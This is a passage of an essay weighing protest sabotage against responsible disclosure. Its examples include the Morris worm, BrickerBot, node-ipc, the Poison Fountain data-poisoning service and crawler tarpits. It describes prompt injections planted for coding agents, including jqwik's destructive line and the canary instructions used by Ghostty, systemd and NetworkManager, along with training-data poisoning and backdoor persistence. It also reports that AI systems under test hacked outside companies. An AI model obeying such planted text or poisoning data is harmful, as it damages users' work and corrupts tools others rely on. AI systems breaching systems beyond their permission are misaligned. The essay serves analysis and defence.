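Poison Fountain has the most plausible target of the three, at least for people who think AI companies have wronged them. But if nobody can stop the technology, as one of the project's own members says, then poisoning can't stop it either, and the project can at most make some models worse. People who had no part in training those models would then be relying on them.

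## Can the person who causes the harm keep it small?

People who defend protest sabotage usually say that the harm is small, and most of their arguments depend on this. The lesser-harm inequality requires estimating the harm before acting, and even careless people keep a right not to lose more than the danger they pose would justify. Someone who smashes a shop window can see the damage and stop, but someone who releases booby-trapped content controls only what they release, and the damage then depends on other people's computers, habits and choices.

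### How limits fail

People may receive a package like jqwik through an automatic update, or because another package depends on it. Its author may know how often people download it, but not whether it runs on a student's laptop or a hospital's server.

The harm is also hard to aim. A program can't detect carelessness, so a protester has to use something it can detect, such as an address in a certain country. Even a good test makes many mistakes if few of the people it checks are real targets. Suppose a package has 100,000 users, the protester wants to hit 2% of them, and the test sorts people correctly 99% of the time. It will pick out 1,980 of the 2,000 targets and 980 of the other 98,000 users, so about a third of the victims will be the wrong people. In the earlier invented example, the act failed if more than about 31% of the direct harm fell on people who weren't liable, so this error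 alone could make the act wrong.

The effects of planted instructions are even harder to predict than those of ordinary code, which does much the same thing on every similar computer. Agents can read the same sentence and act differently. One may refuse, as Claude Code did with jqwik, while another obeys and a third misjudges which files the sentence covers and deletes others too. The loss then depends on what the owner let the agent access and whether there is a backup. The average loss can be small even when one person's loss is severe. If one user in 1,000 loses a year's work and the rest lose nothing, the average is less than two hours per user.

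Protesters can't control who copies their idea. Link replaced his destructive line with a milder one within days, but an imitator might not. No one can fully recall a release, either. Taking jqwik 1.10.0 off Maven Central didn't remove it from computers that already had it, and Amazon had to rely on its customers to delete the bad version of Q.

### A worm that was meant to go unnoticed

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the court record, he wanted to exploit flaws he had discovered to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention or interfering with anyone's work, and it destroyed no files.

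To keep copies from piling up, Morris made the worm check whether a computer was already running one before installing itself. But he feared that programmers would fake a positive result to keep the worm out, so he made it sometimes install itself even when a copy was reported. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, and copies accumulated until computers slowed down or crashed.

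When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley and Purdue worked out their own remedies by the following evening. They also had to take the worm apart, because at first nobody knew whether it did anything else or whether one person or a group had written it.

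The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the worm shut down thousands of computers on a network connecting more than 60,000. The usual figure of 6,000 seems to come from a guess that it infected one machine in ten. The court put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and estimates of the total ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. A protester has to estimate the harm beforehand, with much less information than investigators had afterwards, when they could examine the affected machines.

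A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that he had never meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that the law at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without authorization.

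The worm did some good, because it led the US Defense Department's research agency to set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks, so that experts could work together in the next emergency. But Morris hadn't intended to cause an emergency. If the limit had worked, few people would have noticed the worm, and there would have been much less pressure to found the center. This weakens the case for citing Morris in defence of limited harm, because people acted in response to the harm he failed to limit.

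A line of text like jqwik's doesn't copy itself from machine to machine, so it can't spread as the worm did. Still, jqwik's author had a problem similar to Morris's. Morris wrote a safeguard to keep the harm small, but it failed because he guessed wrong about how the worm would behave on thousands of machines he had never seen.

### Disabling devices to protect everyone else

BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, broke into insecure devices and deliberately disabled, or "bricked", them. Its author defended the damage as a way to prevent something worse. In late 2016, a malicious program called Mirai had taken over large numbers of insecure cameras, video recorders and similar devices, which criminals used to flood websites and internet companies with traffic. According to the security company F5, BrickerBot's author responded with a project called Internet Chemotherapy, which aimed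 to rid the internet of devices that criminals could easily hijack.

BrickerBot is a better case for sabotage than jqwik in one respect. An insecure camera endangers other people, much as an agent with access to customers' records does, and disabling the camera stops attackers from using it. That works even if nobody learns a lesson. BrickerBot's author, known as Janit0r, also claimed to limit the damage, telling the news site Bleeping Computer that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device without damaging it and that bricking was a "plan B" for devices that probably couldn't be secured.

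How far BrickerBot spread is uncertain. Researchers at the security company Radware discovered it on 20 March (Paganini, 2017, *Brickerbot botnet, the thingbot that permanently destroys IoT devices*), and a US government response team issued an alert soon afterwards (LIFARS, 2017). Its author, Janit0r, claimed that the number of disabled devices had risen from about 200,000 in January to more than two million in late April, but a security firm said it couldn't verify this (Silicon UK). By the time Janit0r retired, the claimed total was more than ten million (BGD e-GOV CIRT, *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*).

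Allison Nixon, then director of security research at the company Flashpoint, doubted these numbers. She told the security journalist Krebs (2018) that she had no evidence of mass exploitation. Researchers who run honeypots, decoy devices used to study attacks, told her they had never seen BrickerBot. A reader objected that BrickerBot struck only when something attacked one of its own sensors, so a passive decoy would have missed it. Nixon also thought the method could make matters worse. Some malware shuts out rivals from a device it has infected, and she said BrickerBot often just restarted the device, which could leave it open to attack again.

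There is better evidence for some of the harm to bystanders. On 10 April 2017 customers of Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider, began losing internet and telephone connections. The next day the company said it was the victim of a "malicious hacking event". According to the Bleeping Computer report excerpted in Dissent's *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (2017), the most likely cause was a conflict between two malicious programs targeting the customers' modems. Janit0r said BrickerBot was active on the network at the time. Outside investigators haven't publicly established how much of the outage it caused.

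That summer, malware left thousands of customers of the Indian provider BSNL offline for a long time. BSNL said the affected modems still had their default passwords, and advised users to change them. But a local newspaper reported that modems remained vulnerable after a reset, even with new passwords (Loeb, 2017). If so, the outage did not make customers any safer.

Households used these devices to reach work, family or an ambulance, though Janit0r may have thought of each one as a danger to the internet. Losing a cheap modem is a small harm only if nobody needs it that day. Many households probably used whatever modem their provider gave them and had no reason to know it was insecure. Janit0r also couldn't promise that the damage was reversible. Loeb notes that some devices recovered and others didn't, and Silicon UK reported that a factory reset sometimes failed to restore them.

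The author then gave up the remaining control over BrickerBot by publishing its code. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* pointed out that this allowed other criminals to profit from it. Mirai's creators published their code too, and Nixon called this the most harmful thing they did, because copycats used it to launch many more attacks. BrickerBot's author could no longer prevent a comparable wave of attacks, although nobody has documented one.

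### Aiming at a country

The maintainer of node-ipc had more control than Morris or Janit0r because he could change his own package at any time. He also tried to choose his victims by making the destructive code check whether a computer's internet address seemed to be in Russia or Belarus. According to GitLab's *node-ipc behavior change*, only versions 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 contained that code.

Even so, node-ipc was widely used. The Cyber Post counted more than 350 other packages that depended on it. One of them, a tool for the Vue.js web framework, had over a million downloads a week, as Schneier on Security's *Developer Sabotages Open-Source Software Package* reports. The new version numbers triggered automatic updates for many downstream users, according to SC Media. Most of the people who could have received the change weren't in the target countries, and the maintainer had no list of those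 who were.

An internet address is a poor guide to whose side someone is on. Its apparent location can be wrong, and people who use a VPN may appear to be in another country. Even a correct location doesn't show a person's views or employer. Flashpoint's *The Promise of Open Source Code and the Paradox of ‘ProtestWare’* warned that the code could hit Russian and Belarusian organisations that publicly opposed the war.

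On 17 March 2022, a user who claimed to represent an American non-governmental organisation said that node-ipc had wiped more than 30,000 messages and files documenting Russian war crimes in Ukraine. ITPro's *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'* describes a similar, unconfirmed report from someone who claimed to work for an American organisation in Belarus and said the lost messages documented human rights abuses there. A school student also claimed to have lost the contents of a hard drive.

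People disputed the organisation's story, and no public evidence has confirmed it, so it would be wrong to count 30,000 lost files as part of node-ipc's damage. But the story was believable because the code would have treated an investigator's server in Belarus the same as a government ministry's. The maintainer could not have ruled out such a loss in advance, and he couldn't easily disprove it afterwards because such claims are hard to check.

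His next release dropped the destructive code, but people had already started to react. Russia's largest bank advised its customers to avoid updating their software, or to check the source code by hand. Updates often fix security flaws, so anyone who stopped updating became easier to attack, even if they had never used node-ipc.

### Poison Fountain and the tarpits

People who poison data for AI crawlers give up more control than any of these authors, because they usually can't tell which model will learn from the data, or when. The best-known service for this, Poison Fountain, started around the turn of 2026. Its members say they work for major American AI companies. In a statement on their website, quoted by Futurism, they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species".

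So they do have a safety motive, although it is about humanity's survival and has little to do with how individual users run their agents. Website owners who support the project relay its output to crawlers, and the service generates a new piece for each request. Zhang and colleagues found that its developer announced eleven new versions between February and June 2026, and that each took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything. By June, an owner who had looked at a few samples and joined in February was serving whatever the developer had since decided to generate. A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, warned that people who blindly relay another server's output may end up hosting material that its creator doesn't want to host.

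Poison Fountain is easier to stop than Morris's worm because the developer can switch off the service, and every participating site would then stop handing out new poison. But the developer can't retrieve the poison that crawlers have already stored.

Crawler tarpits seem easier to contain, because they run on the owner's server and trap only programs that visit it. The developer of one tarpit, Nepenthes, made it after Facebook's crawler had requested pages from his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. He wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, a file where site owners list the pages crawlers should avoid. He warned users that Nepenthes was aggressive malware and could trap crawlers for months.

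Zhang and colleagues used Iocaine, a similar tool, to test on their own computers how much work a tarpit makes for a crawler. Their crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it stopped only because they had set a limit of 1,500 requests, with more than 5,000 addresses left to visit. The burden falls on whoever runs the crawler, and they can end it by setting a limit.

This is proportionate to the complaint if the crawler belongs to a company that ignored a request to stay out. But search engines and public archives also send crawlers to websites. On the Nepenthes developer's own site, robots.txt disallowed only the downloads, so a crawler that obeyed the file could still enter the maze, and an archive's crawler did so repeatedly.

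### What has reached the training data?

Most of the reliable evidence about where this material ends up comes from the same study, which researchers mainly at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security published in November 2026. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August and set aside 29 that they couldn't classify as text or code. Three of them then checked a sample of 322 by hand for false claims, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions.

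They found at least one such defect in 219 of the 322 documents, or 68%. The rates for code and text were similar, at 66.5% and 69.6%. More than half of the code samples had broken logic, and about 42% of the text samples contained made-up information. One sports report, for example, described a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Nearly a third of the documents had none of these defects, so the service also supplies a good deal of harmless material.

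AI developers filter out what looks like junk from the data a crawler collects before they train on it. The researchers ran the Poison Fountain code through one public filtering system, built for a code model called StarCoder2, and it kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The result applies only if someone has put the poisoned code in a public repository, which is where that system gets its material. The study didn't test AI companies' private filters, which may do better or worse.

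The researchers also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training, for documents from eight sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites, all run by the developers of the tools concerned. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495, a tarpit on a blogger's website supplied 55, and Poison Fountain supplied only 14. The other five sites, including an independent site using Poison Fountain, contributed nothing.

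A monthly crawl holds roughly two billion pages, so 564 documents in six crawls is about one page in twenty million. The true share is higher, since the search covered only sites that people had talked about. The researchers left out another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites. Even if all of those documents were tarpit output, the share would be less than one page in two million.

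None of this shows that any model has learned anything false. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't train a model on the material they collected. They established that some of it gets into a public archive and that one public filter keeps most of the code. People posting in Poison Fountain's Reddit forum were more confident. About 40% of the threads contained a claim that the poisoning works, while 16% contained some doubt.

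### Who would be harmed if a model learned the errors?

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, gives some idea of what could follow if the project succeeded. They replaced 0.001% of a training collection with medical misinformation they had generated. When the misinformation was about vaccines, the models produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Yet the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the tests researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models, as *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports.

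This experiment can't show that Poison Fountain would have the same effect. The misinformation made up one part in 100,000 of the text, far more than the study of Common Crawl found there, and it concentrated on a single subject, while Poison Fountain's errors range from programming to baseball. But the experiment does show that the harm would fall on people such as patients, who might get bad advice about a vaccine from a corrupted model or from a doctor who had consulted one.

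Errors in code could spread further, because a programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion may pass it on to thousands of customers. If that programmer publishes the result as an open-source package, other projects may depend on it, and crawlers may later collect it as ordinary human work. By then even the people who made the original error couldn't find all the copies.

The harm would also fall unevenly on AI developers. Large companies have private filters and staff who work on data quality. Universities, small firms and volunteers more often rely on public archives and public filters, where this material has turned up. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on Hacker News, one reader asked whether poisoning would entrench the companies that already dominate the field. That seems a real danger, since the largest companies have already collected enormous amounts of text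 from before the project began.

A developer who discovered the problem might not be able to train it away. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) reports an experiment in which a harmful behaviour that researchers planted during a model's early training survived later training on clean data. Scattered mistakes may be easier to correct than a planted behaviour, but nobody has tested this with Poison Fountain's output.

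People have already misled AI products that draw on online content. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (August 2026) reported that groups on Reddit had once got an AI search summary to state that President Trump had died of rabies. The claim reached whoever happened to search, including people who had never asked for an AI summary, though it was easy to check and absurd enough for most people to doubt. The idea of poisoning AI also spreads freely. One Reddit group devoted to it had 46,000 followers within about eight months, and its members may not share, or even know, the aims of Poison Fountain's founders.

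Some supporters accept that models would get worse and think this is worthwhile. On Hacker News, one reader complained that poisoning just makes models "unstable and unsafe", and another replied that the sooner people lose trust in them, the better. A third argued that the longer AI stays worse, the more time humanity has to stop it. Damage could serve the project's aim in this way, but only if a damaged model is less dangerous, and a model that writes faulty code can still run as an agent with access to a company's systems.

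Someone in the same discussion asked what would happen if a person sought medical advice from a poisoned model and died. The reply was that relying on a model for such advice is already unsafe, which is presumably what the poisoning was meant to show. But the corrupted models in the medical experiment passed the usual tests, so one could harm a patient before anyone had reason to distrust it. The reply might be adequate if the errors were obvious enough to warn people off.

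## What does responsible disclosure require, and does it work for AI?

Some people defend poisoning AI models as a way of warning the public not to trust them. Security researchers have long used another way to warn people about dangerous software, called responsible or coordinated disclosure. A person who finds a weakness reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. This is the alternative saboteurs most need to show that sabotage is better than, because it aims to make software safer without damaging anyone's work.

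### From test to publication

The researcher first confirms, without harming anyone, that the weakness is real, normally by testing their own computers or systems whose owner has agreed. Even AI companies can fail to avoid harm when testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in July 2026 that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident about a week earlier.

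The researcher next reports the flaw privately to the developer. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, sends the developer a detailed technical description and often suggests a fix. It normally refuses to share the report with other affected organisations, because wider sharing has led to leaks and slower patches. If the developer doesn't answer, a researcher can turn to a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center, which was founded after the Morris worm.

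The two sides may then agree on a publication date, or the researcher may set one. Project Zero sets one, and it simplified its rules on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team publishes after seven days. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has granted only five exceptions in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that it kept private for 216 days.

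A vendor's fix doesn't protect people until it reaches their devices. A chip maker may send a patch to a phone maker, which then has to build it into an update that customers install. Willis (2025) announced that, to speed this up, Project Zero would tell the public about each report within about a week. Project Zero names the vendor and the product but leaves out the technical details, so other companies know that a fix is coming and attackers learn very little.

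### Why researchers set deadlines

In the 1990s, many researchers complained that vendors ignored private reports of security flaws. Supporters of full disclosure published flaws immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. They argued that users had a right to know about the danger and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors answered that publishing a flaw before a patch existed mainly helped attackers. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

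But letting vendors decide when to disclose flaws also worked badly. Google's researchers did this for more than a decade before Project Zero launched in 2014, and Project Zero says many fixes took over six months and some never came. Deadlines were a compromise that gave vendors time to prepare a patch but didn't let them keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Project Zero later made 90 days the best-known standard.

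Vendors still objected when researchers enforced the deadlines. In January 2015, Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft's software, and then in Apple's, before the companies had patched them (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). This exposed the companies' customers, who had no say and couldn't write a patch themselves.

Project Zero defended its reports by arguing that anyone skilled enough to turn one into a working attack could usually find other flaws anyway. AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If models make it as easy to exploit a published report, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than it was in 2015. But keeping the flaw private also protects people less than it used to, because someone else is more likely to find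 it. Silvanovich concludes that vendors have to fix flaws faster, though Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because an immediate cut could have harmed users.

### Does the threat of publication speed up fixes?

There is good theoretical reason to expect disclosure deadlines to speed up patching. A vendor pays for writing a patch, while its customers suffer most of the losses if the patch is late. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw private. In the model, a vendor left alone usually patches later than would be best for society, and the public body can make it patch sooner by shortening the private period.

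The best-known test of this idea is by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers released patches faster than others.

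Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so this wasn't an experiment. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and found that vendors took longer to patch the public flaws. One possible reason is that security researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, however, the post concludes that private reporting made patches take 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a revised model.

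That conclusion looks like a misreading. In the type of model the post uses, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the coefficients for private reports are positive on average. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patched both faster. Unless the post describes its data backwards, its first model suggests that private reports led to faster patches. The model also fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

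By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. That figure includes fixes that arrived during a 14-day extension, which Project Zero introduced in February 2015 for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. From then until July 2025, 298 flaws were still unfixed after 90 days, and vendors fixed 238 of them during the extension. This suggests that many vendors were timing their work to the deadline.

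But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these flaws the vendors would have fixed just as quickly without a deadline. The choice of which flaws to count also inflated some early figures. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 95% of one group of flaws within 90 days, but the group included only flaws that Project Zero had reported since October 2014 and vendors had fixed by February 2015, which excluded any flaw that took six months to fix. Still, Google had tried private reporting without deadlines for years and found the results poor, and one vendor responded 40% faster over the seven years that Project Zero compared. Deadlines probably do speed up fixes, at least when the vendor has the staff to write them.

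### More reports than people can fix

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security teams access to the company's strongest models. It found more than 100,000 flaws between April and July 2026, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report.

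Someone has to check each report, even the worthless ones, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 after receiving many false ones written by AI.

Accurate reports also cause trouble if there are too many of them. Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week and receives 40 genuine reports at once. About 15 flaws would still be unfixed if the researcher published them after 90 days, and about 32 if the deadline were 30 days. The threat of publication can make people start work sooner, but it doesn't give them more time each week to fix flaws.

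Anthropic is shortening its deadlines anyway. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90 for both, starting with flaws it reports from January 2027. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Project Zero, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It also says that models can help write fixes. It will supply a patch where possible and agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

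The company hasn't always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that it still hasn't published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, which is three times the new deadline. It is now giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Holding these flaws back may have been kind to overworked maintainers, but a deadline that researchers often waive puts less pressure on maintainers to fix flaws in time.

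Vendors also told Project Zero that they might fix a minor flaw before a more serious one because only the minor one has a deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they consider impossible. Project Zero already knew that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Letting maintainers choose whether to receive reports is one way to limit the burden. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends AI-generated reports that no human has reviewed, but only to projects that have signed up.

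### Where AI does not fit the procedure

Responsible disclosure works best when a vendor is responsible for the flaw and can remove it. No vendor can fully patch prompt injection, so someone has to decide how rare a failure must be before the flaw counts as fixed. If an attack works once in 500 attempts, the vendor may try it a hundred times and never see it succeed. A fixed deadline avoids an argument over whether the problem is solved, because the researcher publishes either way, but the published attack may still work.

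One weakness can also affect many vendors. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security said they had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had released fixes for five flaws that the researchers had identified publicly, while many of those they had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may explain the difference, but the researchers may also have waited for fixes before naming those five, and the private reports may be newer.

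Each of those developers has to fix its own product, and any of them could reveal the problem before the others are ready. If the weakness is in a shared standard, its maintainers may have to change it first. Anthropic accepts that such changes can take longer than its new deadlines allow, and says it will work out a timeline with the vendor.

Some vendors exclude certain AI problems from their reporting programmes. When Google set up a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it offered to pay for reports of attacks that make its products take harmful actions or leak private data. It excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model into breaking its own rules, and asked people to report bad answers through the product's feedback tool instead. This is reasonable, since a company can't treat every bad answer as an emergency. But a person whose report is out of scope may never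 learn whether anyone read it.

Responsible disclosure fits careless deployment worst of all, because carelessness is a habit rather than a flaw in a product. Someone who notices that a particular company lets its agent obey emails from strangers can tell that company privately, but no one can identify and write to every programmer who leaves an agent unsupervised. The vendor can sometimes help by changing the defaults. For example, if an agent asks for confirmation before deleting files unless its user has turned that off, one common form of carelessness becomes less likely. A researcher who wants that change can ask the vendor for it.

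### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Testers also need to know that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for testing its systems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise this to people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They pointed out that companies' terms of service often forbid things safety researchers need to do, such as getting a model to produce harmful material.

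Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre to pass each report to every organisation it may affect. The centre would help most with weaknesses that several models share, because a researcher could send one report instead of a dozen. These measures would give people somewhere to report problems that vendors now exclude, though they would not make prompt injection fixable.

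People who test AI in good faith have gained some protection, but it is incomplete. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other businesses, published a model promise that its clients can adopt to protect good-faith AI testing. In the United States, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines good faith partly by the care a researcher takes to avoid harm. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, so a tester's protection still depends largely on what each company has promised. Someone who plants a destructive instruction in other people's software would have trouble claiming any of these protections, since they all depend on trying to avoid harm.

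### What did Cathedral's agents do at Anthropic?

Even when a company permits outside testing, the two sides can find a lot to argue about, as Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral did in October 2026. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier to sell AI security tools. Cathedral used AI agents to take part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to test the company's systems and pays for useful reports.

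Cathedral said its agents got into Anthropic's systems through ordinary business software made by other companies (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to a draft of Cathedral's report, the agents had reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, adds that these systems held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code, or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said its monitoring had flagged some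 of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

The two companies agree on much of this but disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic said Cathedral hadn't fully followed the terms of the bug bounty, hadn't disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice for security research. It said it had reported the findings through the programme earlier that month and had told the makers of the software, whom it didn't name publicly.

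Neither company has published enough to settle the dispute. Reading a few lines of one salary record could be the minimum needed to prove that an intruder could read every record, but copying a folder of them would clearly be too much. Only the logs would show which is closer to what happened. The "12 hours" may also be misleading, since Anthropic says Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into its own software before turning to the outside tools.

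A company like Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems, but it can't necessarily give permission on behalf of the supplier whose software they break into, or of the employees and customers whose details they might read. Without the supplier's permission, a tester might have had to stop after finding the flaw and report it, and Anthropic might then not have learned how far an intruder could get.

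Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a major problem. He said that managing outside software is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, and has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. Cathedral had a commercial reason to make its findings sound alarming, but Anthropic, which had to act on them, could check them.

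### How disclosure differs from sabotage

| | Responsible disclosure | Protest sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The researcher uses their own systems or gets permission, though users don't agree to publication | The people whose work is at risk haven't agreed |
| Warning | The developer hears first and has time to act | People may learn of the danger only from the damage |
| Exposure of third parties | Attackers may use what the researcher publishes | The act itself puts them at risk |
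| Accountability | The developer usually knows who sent the report and can question them | Varies: Link used his name, the Amazon Q intruder hid theirs |
| Remedy | The report explains the flaw and often includes a fix | Victims may have to find the cause and repair the damage themselves |

Disclosure comes closest to deliberate harm when a researcher publishes an unfixed flaw. Users then face a danger they didn't choose, partly so that vendors will take the next deadline seriously. Cathedral's test shows that even private research can expose people who never agreed to it. But unlike a saboteur who relies on the lesser-harm argument, a researcher who publishes an unfixed flaw doesn't need anyone to be harmed for the plan to work, and would be glad if the vendor released a patch the day before.

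Publication also gives people information they can act on. An administrator who reads about an unfixed flaw can switch off the affected feature the same day, but a programmer whose tests have disappeared has to work out what happened before they can protect anything, and may first suspect their own code.

A saboteur's best reply is that nobody acts on polite reports. Some evidence supports this. For example, Google had a bad experience when it left the timing to vendors, and some serious flaws are still unfixed long after Anthropic reported them. A programmer who has spent a year asking colleagues to supervise their agents may reasonably feel that politeness has failed.

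But responsible disclosure is more than a polite request, because the reporter can publish the flaw when the deadline arrives. In the earlier inequality, p0 should therefore be the chance that a report backed by publication would work. Project Zero's record suggests that this chance is high for ordinary software flaws. The Amazon Q intruder had found a flaw of this kind, and Amazon fixed it after learning of it. Batllet's open complaint about jqwik also got a quick result, though press coverage may have helped.

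The reply is much stronger for careless users, because no single address reaches them all and no disclosure deadline applies to them. A saboteur could fairly say that p0 is low for a private report about a habit that thousands of strangers share. But the saboteur could still show these users, in public, what their agents will do.

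## Can the same point be made without harm?

In 2026, several open-source projects used canary instructions to catch contributors who submit AI-written code that nobody has read. The canaries show people what their agents will do without damaging anything. If a protester can make the same point just as well with canaries, controlled tests or plain refusal, sabotage is unnecessary, and unnecessary harm is wrong even when the people harmed are careless.

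### Catching contributions that nobody read

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a maintainer then has to read it. With a coding agent, a person can produce a proposal in two minutes that takes far longer to check. Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto, has strict rules about this, although its *AI Usage Policy* says "AI is Welcome Here". Contributors must disclose any use of AI and understand their code well enough to explain it without AI's help.

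Hashimoto also planted instructions that make an agent add a short text to the contribution, in which the contributor seems to call themselves a dumb "AI driver" with no skills. People who review their changes before submitting them will see the text and delete it, and Hashimoto bans those who don't. He said this catches people all the time, according to YouTube Summaries' *Prompt Injection as a Filter for Lazy AI PR-Slingers* (2026), a digest of a commentator's video.

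*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes milder versions at two important Linux projects, based on press reports and the projects' files. NetworkManager, which manages a computer's network connections, tells agents to include a rare word for a book thief in anything they write to the project, and an automatic check looks for the word. systemd, which starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems, has agents add a note asking the contributor to confirm that they have reviewed the change by deleting the note. This became part of systemd 262, released on 22 September, and *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) calls it a "rather unusual development safeguard".

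None of these projects opposes AI. AI Productivity reports that systemd's maintainers defended their use of AI to review code. One of them, Luca Boccassi, had introduced a bug that four core maintainers missed, and an AI reviewer found it immediately. The canaries are therefore a good example of protest aimed at safety, because the maintainers would be satisfied if people checked what their agents wrote.

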